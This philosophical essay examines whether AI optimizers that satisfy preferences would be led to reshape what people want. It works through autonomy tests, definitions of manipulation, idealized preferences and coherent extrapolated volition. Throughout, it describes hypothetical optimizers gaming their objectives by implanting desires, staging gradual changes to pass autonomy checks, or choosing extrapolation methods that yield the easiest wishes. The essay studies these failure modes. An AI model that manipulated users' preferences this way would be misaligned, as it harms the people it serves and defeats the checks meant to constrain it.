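Frankfurt's view on whether a desire's origin matters seems to have hardened. In a 1971 passage in the Pomona College notes, he wrote that a person can lack free will if the match between what moves him and what he wants to move him is "only a happy chance" and not his own doing. But Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes a later passage in which Frankfurt says that how someone came to have his desires "makes no difference" to judging his responsibility, as long as he is wholeheartedly behind them and they fit the rest of his psychology. By that standard, the hypnotized woman's desire is her own if she is glad to have it.

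### The history of a desire

Many philosophers reject this because of an example that *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) calls psychological twins. Two people have exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, while brainwashers gave them to the other against her will. Only the first seems autonomous, but we can't tell them apart by testing their present attitudes.

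John Christman added the person's history to Frankfurt's model, as Quante (2012) explains in *Autonomous by default*. Under Christman's original conditions, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

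Christman later asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire after thinking hard about it and about an adequate description of how she got it. Weimer suspects this brings the original problem back, because her answer depends on her present outlook. For example, the brainwashed twin would judge the brainwashing by the values it gave her.

According to Weimer, Alfred Mele's own test is that a person doesn't autonomously possess a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and, as a result, is practically unable to shed it. These capacities include the ability to assess and revise her values. In the 2025 paper, Mele imagines an exceptionally kind woman who worked hard to become that way. Manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer overnight, and many of us would hesitate to hold her responsible for what she does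 the next morning.

A preference formed without manipulation may still need to be excluded. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so she can study the experience. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and wants to get rid of the desire but can't. She chose to acquire the desire, but she no longer controls whether she keeps it. An optimizer would therefore have to keep checking a preference after it forms.

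L. W. Sumner builds similar requirements into his theory of welfare. He equates welfare with authentic happiness, meaning informed and autonomous satisfaction with one's life. Thomas Søbirk Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, quotes Sumner's explanation of why we shouldn't take a hopeless beggar's contentment at face value. Such people may not be wrong about any fact, but they have "never had the opportunity to form their own values at all". Sumner applies these requirements only to those who can meet them, so the baby's hunger would count.

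Thomas Petersen objects to the information requirement with a case in which a stranger points a toy gun at your head and counts to ten. Your terror rests on the false belief that the gun is real, so Sumner's theory seems to imply that those ten seconds were not bad for you. An optimizer that followed this requirement could frighten people with fake threats without lowering its score.

Here is how the tests apply to the four cases, treating Sumner's requirements as a rule for desires.

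| A desire counts if | Hypnosis | Advertisement | School | Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person endorses it | Counts if she is glad to want the book | Counts unless he is ashamed of his vanity | Counts unless she wishes she were less bookish | Counts |
| She would not have resisted its development | Excluded if she would have objected | Usually counts | Probably counts | Depends on what she would have noticed |
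| It did not bypass her control and become unsheddable | Excluded if she can't shed it | Counts | Counts | Probably counts |
| She is informed and autonomous | Excluded | Excluded if it relies on a false belief | Counts unless the school indoctrinated her | Excluded if the truth would change her mind |

Tests based on a preference's history work fairly well for hypnosis. Their results are much less definite for the tutor, even though gradual influence like the tutor's is closer to what deployed systems can do.

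### Producing the endorsement as well

An optimizer can produce whatever attitudes the test looks for, just as it could change the wish not to be altered. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher levels of desire can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination can shape those too. If we ask whether the woman endorses her own endorsement, we have the same doubt about her answer, and about her answer to every further question of this kind.

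People's preferences can be easy to manipulate. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers secretly changed participants' recorded answers about their preferences. Participants often altered their views to match the false record.

The optimizer in the earlier example could replace a person's ten desires using 4 units. If she had no wish to be left alone, altering her was worthwhile as long as it took fewer than 49 units. If the score counts only desires that people endorse, the optimizer can use almost 45 more units on each person to produce the endorsement and still gain. The test therefore increases the units needed for manipulation but does not rule it out.

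An optimizer can pass tests that look at a desire's history by planning that history in advance, even though it can't change the past. Suppose half of all pupils would resist if the tutor switched to free music all at once, a tenth would resist a change over six months, and almost none would resist one over two years. The tutor can then make nearly every pupil's new taste count as autonomous under Christman's original test by spreading the change over two years.

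A defender of Christman can reply that the pupil would resist if she understood the whole plan, including the owner's reason for it. Perhaps she would, but someone has to decide which facts belong in the description of the plan. The girl's English teacher also works for a salary, and we don't think this spoils the girl's love of poetry.

Mele's test leaves the optimizer different opportunities. It could implant desires that people are able to shed, then ensure they never have a reason to. It could also create new beings. Mele imagines Athena, who comes into existence with a full set of values and a robust ability to shed any of them. He isn't sure such a being is possible, but has argued that she could hold those values autonomously, because she had no earlier capacities for her maker to bypass.

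According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually answer the regress by placing conditions on the reflection, such as requiring it to be free of distorting influences. This is a sensible way to stop the regress, but it requires us to know which influences distort a person's judgment and which improve it, and we can't learn this from her own approval.

### What counts as manipulation

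We might instead define manipulation directly and exclude the preferences it produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes many attempts at this. On one definition, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. This covers hypnosis, but read literally it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which people do think about. If we broaden the definition to any influence that isn't rational, it covers too much, including wearing a suit to a job interview.

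Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The definition fits the tutor well. But it does not cover nagging, which is done openly, and an optimizer could avoid counting as manipulative by publishing an accurate account of its methods that few people would read.

Joel Rudinow's definition of manipulation covers deception and playing on a person's supposed weakness. It applies to someone who pressures a lonely man into buying things by threatening to end their friendship. But to use it, we have to decide what counts as a weakness. The advertisement relies on the man's admiration for an athlete, but a good teacher may also rely on a pupil's admiration for her.

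Philosophers disagree about advertising partly because they disagree about the facts. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it the manipulation of consumer desire. Robert Arrington argues that it very seldom manipulates anyone. Michael Phillips concludes from a large body of evidence that some advertising does manipulate people, but that critics vastly overestimate its power. If Phillips is right, excluding every desire that an advertisement encouraged would remove many ordinary wants that people would have had anyway.

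Most of these definitions assume a manipulator with intentions, so they are hard to apply to an algorithm. Michael Klenk's definition fits better. He says manipulators choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person they influence. A system designed to select whatever gets the most clicks chooses this way. It may still show people good reasons when those get the most clicks, but under Klenk's definition it is manipulative even when the result is harmless, because of how it selects what to show.

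### Upbringing and legitimate change

Counting only the desires people would have formed without interference doesn't work if "interference" includes all influence. A child whom nobody influenced would have no language and few of the desires we care about. When the system is a school, the inaction baseline doesn't give us uninfluenced desires either, because children who get no lessons still form their tastes under other influences.

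Some defenders of nudges argue that if influence is unavoidable, choosing it deliberately isn't manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Jones is on a crowded subway train where passengers can't help bumping into each other, and he deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival will be late for an interview. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse him. Similarly, the tutor has to choose some piece of music every week, but that doesn't justify choosing pieces in order to change the pupil's taste for the benefit of the tutor's owner.

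Yet the school also chooses poems deliberately, so deliberate choice can't be what makes the tutor worse. Unlike the tutor, the school is trying to do the girl good, but relying on that difference requires a view of what is good for her. Nora Ammann suggests another difference.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann proposes judging legitimacy by the process of change rather than the resulting values, based on how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

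Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley becomes obsessed after a recommender system keeps suggesting videos about it. She considers Daniel's change largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate. Finley's is somewhere in between, because he could have stopped watching, but the system may have made him less likely to consider stopping.

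This explains what is good about the school, if the school encourages the girl to question what she reads and lets her decide later that poetry bores her. Designers could also apply it by building a control that shows the pupil how her lessons have changed and lets her go back. But the tutor could leave that control in place and steer her so gently that she never wants to use it. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point and doesn't think it settles every case. Her view would also forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, which some people will find unacceptable.

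### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on influence, none of which requires sorting desires by origin. They distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The limits differ a good deal in how well anyone could measure them.

| Limit | What it requires | Possible measurement | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
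| Inner coherence | Her wants, goals, commitments and values should not stay in conflict | Count the pairs of options that they rank differently | She may have no clear ranking at each level |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back, she should not prefer some readily available alternative | Ask her at the end | The system may have shaped her answer |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences should not move too far or too fast | Compare similar people with and without the system | Someone must choose the comparison and the limit |
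| Epistemic integrity | Factual beliefs behind her preferences should not become less accurate | Score her predictions against what happens | Works only where reliable evidence exists |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When her preferences are unclear, she should keep her options open | Estimate how much her actions affect what happens next | Must include her ability to change her mind |

Accuracy about facts is the easiest to test. Suppose the tutor leads the pupil to believe that she has a 90 percent chance of passing an exam, and she fails. Her Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error, is 0.9² = 0.81. It would have been 0.25 if she had said 50 percent. Over many pupils, such scores would show whether the tutor makes their expectations less realistic. But the pupil whose taste has changed may have no false beliefs about music, so this limit would not protect her.

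Researchers can estimate influence with randomized trials like the one on warm chatbots. However, Kanwal and Tran's formula compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, and an average can hide a large effect. Suppose a tutor tosses a coin to decide whether to make a pupil who is indifferent to jazz (0) love it (+1) or hate it (−1). Her expected attitude is still 0, so the measured influence is zero even though her taste is certain to change. Comparing the full distributions of outcomes would fix this.

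The other limits are harder to test. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for empowerment and don't specify how to represent the layers of preference or how much conflict or regret to tolerate. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. A counselor ought to change what an addict wants, perhaps by a lot, but the influence budget restricts her influence in the same way as a dealer's.

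They suggest that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. This seems sensible, and regulators could start before philosophers agree on a definition of autonomy. Companies would at least have to measure changes in preference that many now have no reason to look for.

### Desires that someone already has

Even a perfect test of autonomy would not show that we should ignore desires that fail it. Suppose a sect manipulated a man into joining as a teenager, and at sixty he wants above all to be buried beside the friends he made there. Ignoring that wish would wrong him a second time. This is why Dietz thinks the hypnotized woman benefits from getting her book once she wants it.

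Ignoring such desires can reward manipulation. Suppose satisfied desires count as 1 and frustrated ones as −1. In the earlier example, the optimizer could satisfy only 100 of people's 1,000 desires, for a total of 100 − 900 = −800. If it instead uses 400 units to manipulate all 100 people into replacing their desires with new ones, none of the new desires counts, so the total rises to 0 and the optimizer has no reason to give anybody anything.

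The usual reply is that we can honor a desire while forbidding anyone to create it. The machine would count the desires people have, whatever their origin, but a separate rule would forbid it to manipulate people. It would bury the man beside his friends but would never recruit a teenager into the sect. This is much better than setting a to 0, and it matches how we treat people who have already been manipulated.

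The machine would still need a definition of manipulation, and would have a reason to look for methods that raise its score but fall just outside that definition. The rule also wouldn't stop it from letting others manipulate people. If an advertiser makes a whole region want things that are easy to supply, a machine that runs the region's budget will score higher, so it has a reason not to regulate the advertiser.

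An absolute rule against manipulation might also be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Many people would think the friend justified, though another way would have been better. If the machine may make exceptions like this, it needs a standard for how much good justifies one. Measuring that good by satisfied desires would let it manipulate people whenever the gain was large enough, and in a system with millions of users, even a small change in what people want can produce a large gain.

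## Counting what people would want if better informed

Another repair is to check whether a person would still have a desire if she knew more, regardless of where the desire came from. Theories of this kind count idealized preferences, which are what she would want, or would want for her actual self, under improved conditions such as full information and clear reasoning. Muehlhauser and Helm, who warned that an optimizer might rewire people to lie on the ground, recommend these theories as a promising basis for machine ethics.

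In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a coauthor give a typical example. A man reaches for a glass because he thinks it holds water, but it holds bleach. A machine that gave him the glass would poison him.

This case may not call for anything new. The man wants the glass only as a means to a drink of water, and most desire theorists already ignore what people want only as a means. Murphy (1999) argues that the simple desire theory has a principled way to handle desires that rest on false beliefs. But other cases are harder to handle this way. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. She may well want the marriage for its own sake. He also points out that someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, yet would love it.

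### From corrected beliefs to an ideal advisor

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, develops this proposal in steps. In the first version, something is good for a person if she would want it knowing all about it and its consequences. This handles the bleach case, but she may also need to know about the alternatives and be clever enough to understand what she learns. She can't learn how two films would each affect her just by reading about them, so she may need to experience the options too. Finally, she must be instrumentally rational, choosing effective ways to achieve her ends.

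Harsanyi defines a person's true preferences as those he would have if he had all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. By this definition, Ron, the pneumonia patient who asked for the useless medicine, truly prefers the one that would cure him.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or result from it. For example, a man who grew up poor and still hoards money might lose the urge after picturing, each time he feels it, that his savings already cover everything he needs. Nobody may coax him, praise him or tell him what he ought to want, because only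 the facts and his own reflection are supposed to change him.

All these versions have trouble when the informed person has different needs from the actual one. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and doesn't want to look it up. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated laborer's informed self has learned mathematics and wants to prove theorems, but that desire has little bearing on what would make the laborer's life good.

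Peter Railton therefore treated the informed self as an advisor. On his account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation while "fully and vividly informed" about himself and his circumstances, and made no errors in thinking or in choosing means to his ends. The advisor can enjoy theorems without recommending them to the laborer, and can tell the filmgoer to check the times.

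### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to everyone at once. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a superintelligent machine should start from what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Knew more | Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B |
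| Thought faster | With another week's thought, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who doesn't hate |
| Had grown up farther together | The machine predicts how people would influence one another, not what each would decide alone in a padded cell |

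The machine should also leave out any desire Fred would not want it to include. It would work this out from a detailed model of each person's mind, without educating anybody.

Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation of Fred's wishes short-distance if Fred would readily agree with it once someone explained it, and long-distance if he would find it incomprehensible. He thinks people should make only short-distance guesses on each other's behalf, because we guess badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If a politician claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested, Yudkowsky wouldn't believe him. He says a superintelligence calls for different precautions, but anyone who chose preference satisfaction because it defers to people should worry that Fred's protest no longer settles what he wants.

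If one person, or humanity as a whole, might develop in several directions, the machine should keep the options open and wait. If different people's wishes conflict, it should consider how strong and consistent the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Preventing something should require less agreement than bringing something about. If the machine finds that humanity doesn't want anything coherent, it should stop safely instead of forcing an answer.

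Yudkowsky revised the proposal before he finished publishing it, and called the essay "already obsolete". He had come to see these rules about agreement as features of a pleasant world to live in, but they might make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt. He meant extrapolated volition only as a starting procedure that could replace itself with whatever people would prefer. He also admitted that a selfish 80 percent might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. As a safeguard, the programmers, or a "Last Judge" who looked at the predicted outcome, could switch the machine off but not adjust the result.

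His later view is more cautious. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page he helped to write, still presents the proposal as the ideal goal for a superintelligence that its makers could align perfectly with a very complicated target. But it advises against trying this with a first advanced AI, which it says should carry out limited tasks. To guard against selfish majorities, it also suggests using the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors to approve or reject the outcome. If the outcome is rejected, the machine would try again without the parts of people's thinking that would lead them to disregard everyone else if they had the power.

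In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note about one way of combining wishes, Bostrom's parliamentary model. Imaginary delegates bargain over decisions, and in the original version a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if they don't agree. Thomas Cederborg had pointed out that this rule rewards malice. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in a hell that is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For the others, a random dictator has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would do better to give the 1 percent everything in return for no hell, which is worth 0. Yudkowsky agreed, and wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement the proposal, and that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't attempt it.

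### Lives that nobody could compare

Sobel and Rosati doubt that anyone could be fully informed in the required sense. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's argument, describes someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. We can compare licorice and peach ice cream because eating one doesn't change our tastes. But a normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she might have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

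Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, considers letting the advisor, a fully informed version of the person, live each life in turn, with amnesia after each one, and then restoring all her memories. But remembering a sympathetic life after several obtuse ones may be very unlike living it, and the process might drive her mad. Her views would also change over time, so there would be many advisors who disagreed. Sobel concludes that the approach is "unworkable".

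Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such an advisor to be impossible. He adds that we could require only the information a person can take in, and this seems enough for many choices. But this requirement makes a person's good depend on her mental limits, which a powerful machine might be able to change.

Another reply is that a machine needs only a good estimate of what people value, whereas a philosopher who defines value needs the right answer in every case. Crazy88 and a coauthor suggest a parliament for each person, whose delegates are simulated versions of her that developed from different starting times and along different paths. The delegates vote and trade, so none of them has to live every life or undergo amnesia. This avoids three of Sobel's four objections but has its own problems. No delegate has the experience to compare her own life with all the others. And if most paths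 would drive the person insane, choosing delegates at random would give the insane a majority.

### The order in which the facts arrive

Even a person who could take in all the facts might reach different conclusions depending on how she learned them. David Velleman raised this problem for Brandt's procedure, since the same fact can affect someone differently as a statistic, a photograph or a story, and all of these might count as vivid. Don Loeb also criticized full-information theories. The order of the facts raises a similar difficulty. A student deciding whether to become a nurse may find the long shifts worthwhile if she first pictures a patient she saved, but if she first pictures years of exhaustion, she may distrust the appeal of saving that patient.

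Ten facts can be taught in 3,628,800 different orders. If the order affects what a student ends up wanting, someone has to choose one, and an optimizer that was free to choose would pick the order that left the student with the preferences that were easiest to satisfy.

What a person would want if better informed may depend on the order in which she learns the facts. One answer is to count only the preferences she would form in any order. Yudkowsky's rule of leaving options open when predictions diverge works in much the same way. This is a good safeguard against a machine that picks the order producing the preferences easiest to satisfy, but it may give no answer about the choices people find hardest, such as careers.

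Some things also change people's minds without giving them a reason. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a rotating spiral pattern that in effect hacks the brain. The procedure must exclude such things, so its designers have to say what makes an influence an improvement.

### Advice from a stranger

If the advisor learns enough, the person she advises may no longer recognize her. Rosati argues that this breaks the link Railton himself wanted between a person's good and what that person cares about. In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this feels to them, her advisor needs an empathy that the woman lacks. The woman may therefore see no reason to take the advice, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie merely because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate wants her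 to.

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers a related argument of Rosati's by saying that personal ideals are part of what motivates us. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, her advisor appeals to something she already cares about. This reply helps a good deal with people who want to improve, but not if she is content to be blunt.

Shemmer worries instead that Railton's account doesn't specify how the advisor should decide what to recommend. When John wants his neighbor to clean their shared path, he is thinking of his own convenience. An advisor might likewise want leisure for himself and hard work for his less informed self. We could require him to be benevolent, but that means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to define what is good for someone.

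Shemmer himself suggests that the advisor may give only advice he could justify to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. If the advisor has converted to a religion, and the facts permitted this but didn't require it, he can't tell the actual person to convert just because he did. Shemmer thinks this is the best reading of Railton but still doesn't fit our ordinary idea of well-being.

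Sobel's fourth objection is the most alarming for a machine's designers. An advisor used to a perfect life might see her actual self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that her actual self would be better off dead. Crazy88 and a coauthor admit that their parliament may not prevent this. A commenter on Arbital suggests giving the advisor only the knowledge and skills that the person could have acquired with enough time, so that the person's life would look misinformed to the advisor but not hopeless. One could also require the advisor to judge that life by how it feels to the person living it, rather than by how far it falls short of her own.

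### Whether better information stops reshaping

Even if none of these objections is fatal, an optimizer may have a reason to change what people want, depending on which selves we idealize. Dietz distinguishes two versions of the view. One counts only what a person's present self would want if informed, and the other also counts what her possible future selves would want if informed.

The first version gives an optimizer no credit for making Kate want a red tree near the Sydney Opera House, because she doesn't want one now and there is no reason to think that learning more facts would change that. Yudkowsky's theory of what is right works similarly, because it ties the answer to the person as she is at one moment. Arbital compares this to counting apples. A pill that makes you want to kill people doesn't make killing right, just as a pill that makes you think there are seven apples on a table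 doesn't add one to the six that are there.

But Kate is safe here only because the objective starts from her preferences before any pill. Making those preferences better informed adds nothing, since Hibbard's objective, which scores the future by people's present preferences, would leave her alone just as reliably. If someone had given her the pill yesterday, a better-informed Kate today might still want the red tree just as much. The pupil whose music tutor slowly changed her taste could also learn everything about music and still prefer the pieces her tutor's owner supplies for free.

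Counting what people would want if better informed does improve on counting their present desires when those desires depend on a mistake. The malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh might have asked for clean water sooner if they had known what the dirty water was doing to them. Bob would probably stop wanting conspiracy theories if he knew they were false, even if the machine started only after he had become a believer. Derek, whose assistant makes him a poet because he once wanted to be one, might drop the ambition if he could vividly foresee how miserable it would make him.

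The second version, which includes future selves, restores the incentive to change what people want. After taking the pill, Kate might reject her new desire on learning where it came from. But she might well endorse it, like the woman hypnotized into wanting a book, since no fact about the tree or the paint shows it to be mistaken. Brandt's test counts an implanted desire as rational if it is firm enough to withstand the facts.

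Counting only the desires that people would keep if fully informed would weaken the incentive to change what they want, but often not enough to remove it. In the earlier example, the optimizer needed 5 units to satisfy an ordinary desire, or 4 units to replace a person's ten desires with new ones that took 0.1 units each to satisfy. Suppose that people would keep all their original desires if fully informed, but only one in ten of the new ones. Altering a person and satisfying the one new desire that counts would take 4.1 units, which is still less than the 5 needed to satisfy an original desire. If two in ten counted, altering all 100 people would score 200, twice as much as leaving them alone.

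The optimizer could also choose new desires that no fact would undermine. For example, it could make a person want there to be at least fourteen stars. Learning more astronomy would only confirm that she has what she wants, whereas a desire for a miracle cure would disappear once she learned that the cure doesn't work.

Coherent extrapolated volition avoids much of this because the machine starts from the people alive now and predicts how they would develop. According to Arbital, the machine shouldn't simply forecast what civilization will think in a thousand years and act on that, because it would itself influence the answer. However, predicting how people would develop involves imagining a great deal of change. In Yudkowsky's example, a hunter-gatherer named Fred would need years of education before he could specify the code for a safe AI, and different possible Freds would write different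 code.

A machine scored on how well it satisfied Fred's extrapolated wishes, and able to choose how to extrapolate them, would have an incentive to pick the method that produced the wishes easiest to satisfy. It could do this without changing what the real Fred wants. Its designers would therefore have to fix the method independently of the score. Yudkowsky would let them try a few plausible methods to find one that gave a coherent answer, but he thought that trying sixteen in the hope of a better result would mean they had failed.

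## Whether idealized preferences depend on prior value judgments

If designers have to fix the method of idealization before they see the results, they need some way to choose it, and critics think this puts them in a dilemma. If they use purely factual conditions, so that the idealized person only knows more and makes fewer mistakes in logic, the machine may end up serving terrible wishes, because a cruel man can know all the facts and stay cruel. If they instead adjust the conditions until the results look decent, they need a standard of decency, and the results will reflect values they put in themselves. Such a standard is a substantive value judgment, meaning a judgment about what is good or bad that doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

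In the full version of Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. The machine looks into Fred's mind and finds that this is a rationalization, because Fred simply hates Steve. If it only corrects Fred's beliefs, he may still want Steve dead. Yudkowsky therefore has it predict what Fred would think if he hated less, and it finds that he would be horrified. But it could also predict what Fred would think if he had fewer scruples, and it might find that he would be ashamed of having hesitated.

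Yudkowsky favors reducing Fred's hatred rather than his scruples because Fred himself believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. This reason applies to Fred, but not to a man who is proud of his hatred. The machine would then have to either count that man's wish or overrule him by some other standard.

### Settings that someone has to choose

Designers have to make several choices besides deciding which changes count as improvements. Here is how those choices might arise for Lena, who enjoys pork and has never thought much about pigs.

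| Choice | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts she learns | How farmers raise and slaughter pigs | Also what pork dishes mean to her family |
| How vividly | A page of statistics | Working in a slaughterhouse |
| In what order | The slaughterhouse first | The family dinners first |
| Which changes are improvements | Becoming more sympathetic | Becoming less squeamish |
| When to stop | After a week | After a year |
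| Whose views to combine | Only hers | Her neighbors' too, and perhaps the pigs' |

Suppose the procedure has Lena work in the slaughterhouse. After a week she has nightmares and never wants to eat pork again. After a year she is used to the place and eats ham sandwiches on her breaks. Both stopping points seem reasonable, yet they give opposite answers. Lena has more experience after a year than after a week, so we can't dismiss her later preference as less informed.

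We might say that the year has dulled her sympathy, or that after a week she was still in shock. To decide which is the distortion, we would need some idea of how much sympathy a pig deserves, which is close to the question we wanted the idealized Lena to answer. (The tests of autonomy had a similar problem, because someone had to say which influences distort a person's judgment.) Kanwal and Tran also point out that people have preferences at several levels, and that it is unclear which level should have authority if Lena's appetite and her principles still disagree after idealization.

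### Why idealize at all?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, doubts that desire theorists have any good reason to idealize. His argument, which Sobel quotes in his reply, compares idealizing to checking a watch's battery. We check the battery because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch could be wrong. If the watch's reading determined what time it was, checking the battery would be pointless, since any reading would be right. Similarly, it makes sense to improve someone's information if there are independent facts about what is good for her that her desires might miss. But desire theorists deny that there are such facts, because they think her desires make things good for her.

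Enoch considers two other reasons for idealizing desires. One is that idealized desires give more plausible answers than actual ones, but he thinks a theory needs more support than that, since one could construct many theories that give the same answers. The other is that we already trust our desires more after imagining an option fully. Enoch replies that we do so because we ordinarily assume that there are independent facts about value to find. He allows that someone who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value is in a better position. This is a large concession because, as Sobel notes, many desire theorists have proposed such a revision.

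Sobel himself answers that idealization gives a person an accurate idea of what she is choosing. Someone who wants a thing only because she has a false idea of it doesn't, in a sense, want the thing itself. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we might have her cleanse her palate between flavors, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. We can justify these steps without knowing which flavor she should prefer. They reveal facts about how each flavor tastes to her, and those facts are not value judgments.

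This reply is convincing about information. It also answers the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes as saying that nobody can choose among idealizations without looking at their results. But it justifies only changes that give the person a more accurate picture of her options. Fred may know exactly what killing Steve would be like, so Sobel's argument gives no reason to reduce his hatred. It also doesn't resolve Sobel's earlier doubt that anyone could accurately picture every possible life.

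Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Even if Sobel's argument is right, it covers only what is good for the person who has the preferences. Sobel could accept that killing Steve would be good for Fred and still say that nobody should help Fred do it. An optimizer that adds up everybody's satisfied preferences needs a further reason to exclude Fred's wish.

### Sadism, envy and resentment

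Harsanyi thought that some preferences might pass his test of information and careful reasoning and still deserve no weight, so he added a value judgment by stipulation, excluding "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". Suppose 10,000 spectators each want, with strength 1, to see a man humiliated, and the man wants, with strength 1,000, to be left alone. If the machine counts every preference, the total favors the spectators by 10,000 to 1,000, but if it ignores sadistic preferences, the total favors the man by 1,000 to 0.

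Harsanyi argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill toward other people, and that goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt someone else out of malice. In his view, the sadist remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". Most people will agree, but this is a substantive value judgment. The calculation had already counted the victim's objection in full, and Harsanyi overruled the result because he thought the spectators' wish was bad.

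The limits of the exclusion are also unclear. A tenant may oppose a tax break for her landlord because it is unfair or because she envies him, and she may not know which. Harsanyi hoped for a general theory of legitimate interests, which the German philosopher Leonard Nelson had attempted, but admitted that Nelson offered no clear formal criterion. Excluding resentment is especially risky when a machine does it, because people it has treated badly will tend to resent it, and it could then disregard their objections when they have most reason to object.

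In a later paper, Harsanyi also excluded "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic's urge to wash his hands dozens of times a day, or a taste that someone feigns because it is fashionable until he believes in it himself. He did not settle every hard case by such exclusions. Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he wanted to think clearly, while most patients in such pain would want the drugs. Harsanyi would follow each patient's own considered judgment. In this case, he can allow for real differences between people without deciding whether a clear head is worth the pain.

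Idealizing preferences requires a view about which states of mind are good for making decisions. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects to leaving out choices that people make rashly or in great excitement. He argues that this makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. For example, if someone fell in love and moved abroad within a week, a planner who disregarded her choice because she was excited would be preferring caution on her behalf.

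### Purified preferences in economics

Behavioral economists, who study how people's choices depart from the standard theory of rationality, face the same difficulty in practice. They often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticizes this approach.

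In one experiment, students put a price on a coffee mug. Those who had just received the mug and could sell it back gave a median value of $7.12. Those who could choose between a mug and money gave a median of $3.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference looks irrational. But we can't tell from this whether the first price is too high or the second too low.

Purification is least controversial where there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on the person's preferences. If several companies supply the same electricity and a customer picks an expensive tariff because the pricing is confusing, she has almost certainly made a mistake. Infante and colleagues point out that we can rank the tariffs by price without consulting her. This fits Enoch's comparison with the watch. There is no obvious answer of that kind for the mug.

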